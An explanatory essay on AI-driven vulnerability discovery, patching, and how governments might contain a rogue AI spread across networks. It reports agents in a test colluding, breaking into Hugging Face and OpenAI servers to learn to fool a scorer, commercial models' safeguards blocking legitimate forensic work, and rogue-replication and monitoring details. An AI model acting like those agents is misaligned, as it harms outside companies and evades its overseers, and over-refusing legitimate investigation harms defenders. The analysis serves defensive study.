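In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began giving selected defenders early access to a powerful model called Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from the public because it believed that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The partners included organisations that maintain some of the internet's most important software.

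Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the early counts of flaws reported and fixed, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
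| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers fixed 532 in a little over five months, and at that rate the existing backlog would take almost four years to clear. That estimate is probably too high, because maintainers will reject some of the reports and Anthropic may not notice every fix. But most of the possible flaws have not reached a maintainer. Anthropic says that human checking limits the pace, and some maintainers have asked it to report flaws more slowly.

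Organisations repair their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic launched a separate repair tool for businesses and within three weeks counted more than 2,100 fixes made with a less powerful Claude model. These organisations have paid programmers who can change the code without asking an outside volunteer.

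The security company VulnCheck is the project's most persistent critic. Its researcher Patrick Garrity reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's detailed public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, compared with 629 in its summary. He also found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he could trace to Anthropic. This low count could mean that the flaws were not very dangerous, or that developers fixed the dangerous ones in time. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since VulnCheck sells tools for deciding which flaws matter and Anthropic sells the models that find them.

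The reports also vary in quality. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic. Anthropic also offered open-source projects an optional scanning service that left more of the checking to them. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from this service, confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. If each report took two hours to check, they spent 50 hours on the 25 they assessed. Among flaws that both Claude and project maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

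### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for security work, while Daybreak Red offers models trained to find flaws and show how an attacker could exploit them, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. One part of the programme, Patch the Planet, gives open-source projects proposed fixes as well as reports of flaws. By 25 October 2026 it had 1,995 findings in 68 projects, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). Its contributors had written 679 fixes, and maintainers had accepted 466.

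Maintainers had therefore accepted fixes for about 23% of the findings, compared with 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The projects and counting methods differ, but it makes sense that overworked maintainers would respond faster to a proposed fix than to a report alone. Trail of Bits, the security company that runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, examined more than 130 changes that projects had accepted and found 21 new faults, about one for every six changes. Most stopped a feature from working properly, and the company says none weakened security.

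Reports of OpenAI's largest search differ on how many flaws maintainers had fixed. In November OpenAI said its new model GPT-6 Cyber had found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays one report that all of them had been patched and another that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 "potential issues". The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per reported flaw, which is little compared with the cost of the skilled time needed to review the repairs.

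Smaller projects with close human supervision have produced clearer results. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software for MikroTik network equipment. The researchers tested the flaws on real systems, MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

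### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start only until attackers can get a similar one. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated network attacks that AISI used before it introduced the harder test described above. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models overall. AISI found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

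If that gap applies to Mythos Preview, open-weight models with similar skills would appear between August and November 2026. The gap may be wider for a restricted model, because rival developers cannot use its answers to train their own models. At the beginning of November, maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

Finished fixes also take time to reach users. Suppose owners install a fix on half of the still-unpatched machines every 60 days. After *t* days, the share still open to attack is (1/2)^(*t*/60). The table compares this pace with a faster one.

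| Days since the fix | Still open if half are patched every 60 days | Still open if half are patched every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% |
| 30 | 71% | 23% |
| 120 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 210 | 9% | less than 0.01% |

At the slower pace, a quarter of the machines are still unpatched after 120 days, about when open-weight models catch up. For a program on a million machines, that is 250,000 targets. This assumes the fix was ready on the day the closed model appeared. If defenders needed 60 days to find the flaw and write the fix, half the machines would still be unpatched at that point. By the timing condition, only the faster group would be nearly safe. Real patching is less regular, since some owners forget a machine and never update it.

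The four-month gap matters most for flaws that attackers have not yet discovered. Once a fix is public, attackers can use a weaker model to find the flaw from the fix, so the first few days matter. In November 2026 the US government gave its agencies three days to fix an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already exploiting. At the slower pace in the table, 97% of machines would still have been vulnerable when that deadline passed. Early access therefore does little for organisations that install fixes slowly, and each new fix gives attackers another way into their systems.

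The number of fixes makes it harder to install them promptly. Hackaday, citing the security journalist Brian Krebs, reports that Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security fixes between January and mid-November 2026, after averaging about 100 a month in 2025. Organisations with few staff can concentrate on the flaws that attackers are known to use. Of about 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only around 200 had appeared on the US government's list of known exploited ones. That list may become a less reliable guide, because AI makes it practical for attackers to try flaws that people would have ignored.

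Installing every fix immediately is risky, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed. About one in six of the Trail of Bits changes would also have given a cautious administrator some reason to wait. Canonical, which maintains the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written fixes before its engineers have finished testing them. A company could try such fixes on a few spare machines first, then install them on the rest within a day or two. If that is too slow, it can take the vulnerable service off the internet until a tested fix is ready.

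### Who should get the strongest models first

The argument for early access is strongest for organisations that maintain widely used code. If Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, it can protect millions of people who will never use Mythos Preview. If attackers had the same model on the same day, they would already be looking for victims while Mozilla was still finding the flaw and preparing a fix.

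The disadvantage is that a few companies decide who counts as a defender. *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* reports that OpenAI told the reporter, Fernholz, that "thousands" of security professionals were taking part in Daybreak. This is a small number compared with the organisations that need protection. Some researchers complained that restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, since criminals can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Max Justicz, an engineer who studies security as a hobby, had taken two hours to find a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu with Blue's help, but he thought OpenAI had recently made the model worse at finding flaws.

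Justicz said he had joined by uploading a photograph of his driving licence. This light check lets in independent researchers who may find important flaws, but it could also let in a criminal with someone else's licence. Stricter checks would tend to favour large companies and governments that already have good defences. OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access for essential services and organisations with little money. The subsidy may help them find flaws, but it does not pay for the staff who must test and install the fixes.

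Early access also leaves a few companies holding large collections of unfixed flaws, which could leak. The US National Security Agency kept the flaw that WannaCry exploited secret for years, until somebody leaked the agency's attack tool. Anthropic intends to have the flaws it finds fixed, but a thief who stole its list today could probably use many of them. The company initially publishes only a hash of each finding, a string of characters calculated from the details. Outsiders cannot work out the flaw from the hash, but they can later use it to check that Anthropic has not altered its record.

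Secrecy also makes the companies' claims hard to judge. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details. Independent auditors could inspect the findings privately, which would answer part of this objection without helping attackers.

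Giving defenders early access to a restricted model helps temporarily against human attackers. But it gives them no head start if the model itself turns out to be hostile, because the model would already have found the flaws and might be writing the fixes.

### Code that leaves less to repair

Defenders can escape part of this race by removing whole classes of flaws. In older programming languages such as C, a mistake can let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers can often use this to run their own instructions. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. The benefit could be large, since most of the catalogued flaws that Anthropic has published are memory errors, though that share may be high partly because Anthropic scanned many programs written in C.

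Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory errors fell from 76% of security flaws in its Android system in 2019 to 24% in 2024. It did this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, without replacing most of the old code. That worked because flaws are most common in new code, while people gradually find and fix those in older code. But AI is now very good at finding the old flaws that remain, so rewriting old code may become more important.

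In formal verification, engineers write a precise description of what a program should do and then prove mathematically that the program always does it. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports such a proof for the core of a small operating system. The core had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. At the same rate, verifying 30 million lines, roughly the scale of a large modern system, would take about 69,000 person-years.

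AI could make such proofs much easier to produce, and people would not have to trust the AI, because a small, separate program can check every step of a proof and reject it if one is wrong. This makes verified code one of the few complex products that society could safely accept from an AI it distrusts. It also supports Buterin's hope that defenders will eventually have the advantage in software, at least for the parts that are practical to verify.

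People would still have to check that they had proved the right thing. Researchers had formally proved important security properties of the handshake that protects Wi-Fi connections, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make devices reuse an encryption key. The proofs were correct but did not cover this attack. Proofs about software also usually depend on the hardware working as described, and they cannot stop an employee from giving away a password.

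Because verification is expensive, it makes sense to start with small components that protect many others, such as those that check updates or separate one part of a system from another. In a DARPA project, engineers used seL4 to separate the programs on an unmanned helicopter. They then gave professional attackers full control of a less important program, but the attackers could not break out of it to reach the flight controls.

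## Stopping an AI that has spread across computer networks

If defenders do not repair a flaw in time, an AI could use it to copy itself from one network to the next. Defenders would then have to remove copies faster than the AI made new ones. Nobody has yet had to do this against a capable AI. But in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face removed the agents within days, but it took another week to establish whose they were.

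### Why there is no single switch

An AI that runs in one building is easy to stop, because somebody can cut the power. If an AI has copies on a thousand machines, switching one machine off leaves the other 999 copies running. Those copies would also stay connected, because the internet has many alternative routes.

Copies of the AI may be running on machines in dozens of countries. Police who trace a copy to a foreign server usually need that country's help, and a formal request can take months. Rented servers make the search harder, since an AI with stolen payment details could rent one for an hour and move on before anyone investigated. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes attackers who similarly worked from many short-lived virtual machines and kept changing where they sent commands from.

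Advanced models are harder to hide because of their size. The Slammer worm was less than 400 bytes, so it could run on any vulnerable database server. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fills about a terabyte of memory and needs at least eight AI chips with 141 gigabytes each. Few homes or offices have such a machine. Smaller models can run on a laptop but are less capable. An AI could instead stay in one data centre and send commands to ordinary computers elsewhere, but then whoever controls the data centre can stop it.

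Defenders can remove the AI gradually, as long as they delete copies faster than it makes new ones. If the number of copies would otherwise double every week, removing 60% of them weekly would shrink the total by a fifth each week, and 10,000 copies would take about 41 weeks to disappear. Removing 90% weekly would shorten this to about six weeks. Defenders would also have to repair each machine as they clean it, or the AI could return. And they would have to reach every country, because copies in a country that refuses to help would keep multiplying and could spread to the others again.

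### Computing, money and access

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied "rogue replication", in which an AI outside human control might keep itself running and spread. Such an AI would need a copy of its own weights, money for computing and a way to avoid shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to this. It estimated that a 5% share of one type of fraud, in which criminals use email to trick companies into sending them payments, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The AI could buy chips through shell companies and spread them over many small, hidden sites.

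If chips cost $3 an hour each to rent, an eight-chip server costs about $210,000 a year, and $100 million would keep about 475 of these servers running for a year. But the AI would have to keep earning money, and each payment gives a bank or cloud company a chance to notice it and close an account. An ordinary worm doesn't have this weakness because it steals all its computing.

In 2025, AISI tested many of the skills an AI would need to spread across networks. Two leading models succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests, though AISI thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. That judgement predates 2026, when two OpenAI models took over AISI's well-secured simulated network, showing that AI can gain access to other people's machines. Staying there requires a different skill, because an AI would have to keep its servers paid for and hidden for months while people looked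 for them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages without permission, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

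The agents were trying to do well in the test. Hugging Face believed they wanted to cheat by finding the solutions, according to its statement in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Neither explanation involves hostility towards Hugging Face. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira points out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) that whenever the agents issued a destructive cloud command, they used a setting that only simulated the result.

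| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The agents begin their wider campaign against outside services |
| 11–13 July | The agents are inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
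| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of AI that sorts through its security alerts and looks for connections between them. The date of detection is less clear. In its statement of Thursday 16 July, the company said "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July or later. But *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, in Tom's Hardware, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that the intrusion ended on 13 July, so detection would have been on Saturday 11 July.

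The weekend probably slowed the response. Willison reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents gained administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

To contain the attack, Hugging Face closed the agents' way in, rebuilt the machines they had taken over and cancelled the passwords and access keys they had stolen. It could do this without knowing who the attacker was. Willison reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel access keys that the agents had obtained, Hugging Face had already done so.

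The company also had to work out what the agents had done from logs of more than 17,000 actions, most of which had failed. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse the logs, and estimates that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, including Anthropic's, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen access keys in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. Its experience supports Buterin's case for open models, although attackers can download GLM-5.2 too.

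Removing the agents from Hugging Face did not stop them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they targeted OpenAI's own network from 13 to 19 July and gained full control of a group of research servers. An OpenAI team had noticed some unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what that activity meant. OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 16 or 17 July (accounts differ) to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

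OpenAI could then end the episode fairly easily, because the agents were running on its own computers. It stopped the tests and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. If that model had copied itself to servers elsewhere, these steps would not have stopped it.

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company wants to eventually make shutdown automatic in severe cases. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitoring would detect future incidents, since OpenAI improved it using lessons from this one.

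People can also stop an attack by reviewing code before it spreads, since a change to a popular program can reach every machine that installs the next version. In a UK test in July 2026, a human maintainer of open-source software rejected malicious code. But one rejection is little evidence of how often reviewers would catch such code. If they caught 95% of malicious changes, an AI that sent one to each of 50 projects would still have a 92% chance of getting at least one accepted. Overworked maintainers have less time to check code carefully, and reviewers may trust the wrong person. In 2024 an engineer discovered a hidden way into many Linux systems that a contributor to the XZ Utils project had planted after about two years of helpful work. He found it only because logging in had become half a second slower.

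### A nuclear pulse

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a much worse situation, in which an AI has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. The study comes from RAND, the research institute where Baran designed his distributed network. It examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone, and leaves out local ones, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

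The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires and can destroy connected electronics. At its strongest, the pulse would reach about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. A building with metal walls and no windows would weaken it tenfold, to 50 volts across the same wire. Vermeer suspects that large data centres are especially well shielded, so the pulse might do less damage to the AI's computers than to equipment in ordinary homes.

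One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would exceed three-quarters of its full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

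The pulses could destroy electricity grids and communications over huge areas, and people might need both to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option, even as a last resort. It is hard to think of a case where they would be the best option. Defenders who know which data centres the AI is using can cut the power there. Otherwise, they would have to black out whole regions and hope that the AI was in one of them.

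### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would try to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it.

The first method uses the Border Gateway Protocol, the system through which networks announce which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Cloudflare accidentally withdrew the announcements for about 1,100 blocks of addresses in February 2026. To do this worldwide, the US government would need control of almost all the largest networks, most of which are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

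Another way is to disable the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this directory. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this might be the more practical approach. But many computers keep copies of directory entries, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could also store the numerical addresses it needed, so the shutdown might barely affect it even though people would lose access to most websites.

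Governments could also disconnect the physical links. Vermeer counts more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and over 600 working or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting them all would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and traffic could still use satellites and private cables. Targeting only the hubs would be more practical, as the earlier network models suggest. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most of the world's internet traffic.

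The links left after a partial shutdown would be slow, which would make it harder for the AI to copy itself but would hardly affect its messages. A terabyte of model weights takes just over two hours to send at a billion bits a second, and more than nine days at ten million. A 1,000-character instruction takes less than a thousandth of a second even at the slower speed. A partial shutdown could therefore give defenders more time if the AI had only a few copies, but it would help much less if the AI had already spread widely.

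A shutdown would also interrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and power station controls. Vermeer thinks attacks on routing or the directory might work for a time, but that complete physical disconnection could not be achieved quickly enough to be useful. None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would have to do that separately, without the internet to coordinate the work or distribute the repairs.

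### Sending another AI after it

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised software to compete with the AI or remove it. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up their computing power so that none was left for the AI. It would have to adapt quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to delete it. Ideally it would have an off switch for after the emergency, but the AI might find the switch and use it first.

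The other version, hunter/killer AI, would search for copies of the hostile system and delete them, a job Hibbard had proposed for AIs that follow the rules. One important advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres, while its opponent would have to steal or secretly rent computing power. But Vermeer warns that it might need as much independence as its target to win, and could then escape control itself. If its makers restricted it enough to be safe, it might lose.

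Either kind of software could reach computers worldwide, including those whose owners never agreed to it. It would probably do less damage than nuclear explosions or an internet shutdown, but digital vermin would slow down hospitals' computers as well as the AI's, and a hunter might delete useful programs by mistake. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than either of those options, but calls them highly speculative.

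A cruder version of the idea dates from August 2003, when somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its author programmed it to delete itself the following year, but it produced so much traffic while looking for new machines that it disrupted many networks. This was a small-scale case of the autoimmune problem that Joy had feared from active shields.

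Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the options, using hunter/killer AI to remove the hostile system, internet restrictions to slow its spread, and a nuclear pulse only if everything else failed. The first two measures conflict, because the hunter/killer AI also needs the internet to reach its targets. Governments would have to place it on many networks before cutting the connections between them. Vermeer accepts that even a combination might fail, and concludes that it is essential to prevent such a crisis.

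### Preparing before an emergency

Vermeer also argues that governments that planned together in advance could respond with fast local measures in many countries instead of one drastic measure everywhere. The police operation against Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread other malicious software, is encouraging. In January 2021, after a long joint investigation, police in eight countries helped take over several hundred of its servers. German police then used the captured system to send out software that removed Emotet from infected machines in April. But by November criminals had begun to rebuild it. An AI with hidden copies might recover much sooner, so countries would have to keep working together after their first success.

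Organisations can prepare by keeping backups offline, where an intruder cannot alter them. Some backups need to be old. Signs of intruders at a large heat and power plant in Poland appeared nine months before the attempt to wipe its data. A company in that position with only three months of backups might restore the intruder along with its files. Defenders should also keep repair software, telephone numbers and a tested AI model on their own premises, since they might lose access to cloud services when they need them.

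Someone must have authority to disconnect systems at any hour. If taking a factory offline for a day costs £100,000 and would prevent £5 million of damage from a real intrusion, disconnecting is worthwhile whenever the chance that the intrusion is real is above 2%. Few engineers would risk an unnecessary shutdown on a Saturday night unless their managers had agreed to it beforehand. Hospitals need more detailed plans, because disconnecting the wrong system could harm patients.

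Governments would also benefit from a register of large computing clusters that lists each one's location, owner, power supply and emergency contact. Tracking shipments of advanced chips could help keep it accurate. In an emergency, officials could quickly ask the owners to look for the AI or switch machines off. A register of clusters with more than 1,000 chips would miss the 475 eight-chip servers in the earlier example if they were all in different places, but it would still make running very large numbers of copies harder for the AI. The register would be useful to an attacker, so governments should keep a copy offline and restrict access to it. Cloud companies could find some of the smaller renters through identity checks and monitoring, though this would somewhat reduce customers' privacy.

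Knowing who or what is responsible is also important. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. About a week into the game, RAND told them that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives. The exercise identified attribution as a key need in deciding how to respond internationally. A government that wrongly blamed another country might retaliate against a state whose help it needed. The Hugging Face case suggests that a week may be realistic for attribution, but only because OpenAI had records of what its agents had done.

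On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, one Democrat and one Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the secretary of homeland security ordered it. Developers would also have to report certain events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million of damage or a loss of control, but only if these occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack began in a test, so a developer might argue that it did not have to report a similar attack, even if it harmed an outside company.

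A shutdown order under the bill would suit a case like that one, where the models run on the developer's own computers. The developer could not carry out the order on a stolen copy or on an open-weight model that someone else was running. Buterin's proposed switch inside AI chips could stop those copies too, but only if they were running on new chips that contained it.

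## Surveillance, encryption and civil liberties

Stopping an attack early often means watching people who have done nothing wrong. Kurzweil discusses this in a short passage on asymmetric warfare in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he argues that everything from local policing to nuclear deterrence assumes that people want to stay alive. Threats of punishment do not work on an enemy who is willing to die, so the state has a strong reason to act before any crime takes place.

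Kurzweil's example is the FBI, which was arresting members of suspected terrorist cells without always having enough evidence to convict them. The *New York Times* had argued that the government should release such people and arrest them again only if they committed a crime. Kurzweil answers that by then the suspects might be dead, along with many victims. But he also points out that tyrannies use this reasoning to remove legal protections, and that terrorists may want free countries to restrict their own freedoms. He sees no technical "magic bullet" for the dilemma.

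Kurzweil's partial answer was the encryption trapdoor, a US government proposal that would let officials read encrypted messages. He wanted courts and legislatures to oversee its use. He also expected people to have software running in their bodies and brains by the 2020s, and thought the authorities would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it. He called the potential for abuse obvious and asked for a "middle road", but did not say what it would allow.

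A hostile AI may be as hard to deter as a suicide bomber, but defenders can act early against it without taking away anyone's freedom, for example by pausing a suspicious program for an hour. Defence conflicts with civil liberties mainly when defenders watch people because any of them might direct an AI to attack.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known case for watching everyone. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have removed all three from the world, and the method would eventually have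 leaked.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states co-operate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

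He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs | Policing that stops attacks in advance |
| 2a | Powerful states gain from using destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
| 2b | Many people each gain from doing slight harm | Much worse global warming | Global governance and regulation |
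| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that nobody intends | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, which may not be enough |

Surveillance of citizens mainly addresses type 1, which would include an AI model that helped anyone make a plague. Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as a possible example of type 2a. He doubts that such surveillance would help with type 2a and thinks it might make matters worse. His case for surveillance is therefore much stronger for people who misuse AI than for a misaligned system built by a government or large company.

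Very few attackers would be enough to make type 1 dangerous. Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying and succeeding. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 63%

Over ten years the risk is more than 99.99%. To reduce the annual risk to 1%, states would have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed.

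The result depends on how likely people are to use such a weapon, which nobody can measure. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, or more than 8,000 people worldwide. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If each person's yearly chance in the example were one in 100 million, the risk would be only 1% a year, but almost 10% over a decade.

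Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would reduce the risk by only about 5–10%, because devastating civilisation with a future weapon might take one attacker or thousands. Suppose the number needed is between one and 10,000, with each of the four tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers covers about 0.3 of a step, so it would prevent catastrophe in 0.3/4, or 7.5%, of cases.

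### The freedom tag

Bostrom uses a "freedom tag" to illustrate what effective policing might require. Everyone would wear the tag around their neck, and AI would interpret the recordings from its cameras and microphones in real time. If the AI detected something suspicious, a "freedom officer" would look at the video and could question the wearer or send the police. The system would blur intimate body parts, and both AI and people would monitor the officers for abuse.

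He calculates that if a tag cost about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which was slightly more than 1% of world output at market exchange rates and less than 1% after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries.

The number of officers would depend on how often the AI raised an alarm. If officers spent five minutes a year on each of 8 billion people, the world would need about 370,000 officers, each working 1,800 hours a year. At five minutes a day, it would need about 135 million.

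Bostrom's "freedom tag" is an illustration, and he made its name Orwellian on purpose. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let a majority impose its views and make people afraid to say anything unusual. In the paper, he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises the idea but accepts that Bostrom was offering one reason for surveillance, not concluding that it would be best overall.

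Bostrom's argument about timing is more troubling. A system like this would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of its powers unused, which he admits would create "turnkey totalitarianism". The risk of abuse would accumulate, just as the risk from attackers does. If the chance of a ruler turning the system against the public were 2% a year, it would be about 45% over 30 years.

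He also suggests narrower measures, such as checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories or limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. These measures protect against only some dangers, but they don't intrude on most people's lives.

### A hundred thousand innocent suspects

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose a country of 100 million people contains ten plotters, and a test detects 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people. The test will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 10,000 is a plotter.

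Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. This test would implicate 10,000 innocent people for every real plotter. To get that down to 100, it could flag at most one innocent person in 100,000.

A second test with the same accuracy would reduce the 100,000 innocent suspects to 100 if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap. A chemistry teacher who buys unusual materials and reads about explosions might fail both tests for the same innocent reason.

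The harm also depends on what officials do with the results. Spending an hour on each suspect would occupy about 55 officers for a year, which a large country could easily manage, but a careful plotter might pass such a brief check. Arresting all 100,000 would be an enormous injustice. Ten cases are also too few to confirm that the test detects 99% of plotters. A hostile AI could make the system useless by planting suspicious searches on a million innocent people's phones.

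### Keys for the police

A trapdoor of the kind Kurzweil discusses usually depends on a spare key. Under the Clipper Chip scheme of the 1990s, a trusted third party would have kept copies of the keys to encrypted messages and given them to the police when the law allowed. The US government abandoned the scheme. When American and British leaders later asked for similar access, 15 security experts, including Schneier, set out their objections in *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann et al., 2015), which identifies three general technical problems.

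Modern messaging programs can delete each key right after using it, so a thief who steals one cannot read earlier or later messages. This is called forward secrecy, and developers would have to give it up if the police needed to read old messages. The police would also need access to a vast range of programs, so hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add and test new features. Each feature could introduce a flaw, and keeping its use secret would make testing harder.

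Third, the spare keys would be extremely valuable to a thief. Engineers normally keep such keys offline or split them among several holders. If three holders each had an independent 5% chance of losing their part to a thief in a given year, the chance of all three losing theirs that year would be about one in 8,000. But Neumann and colleagues think both precautions are impractical because the police want quick access.

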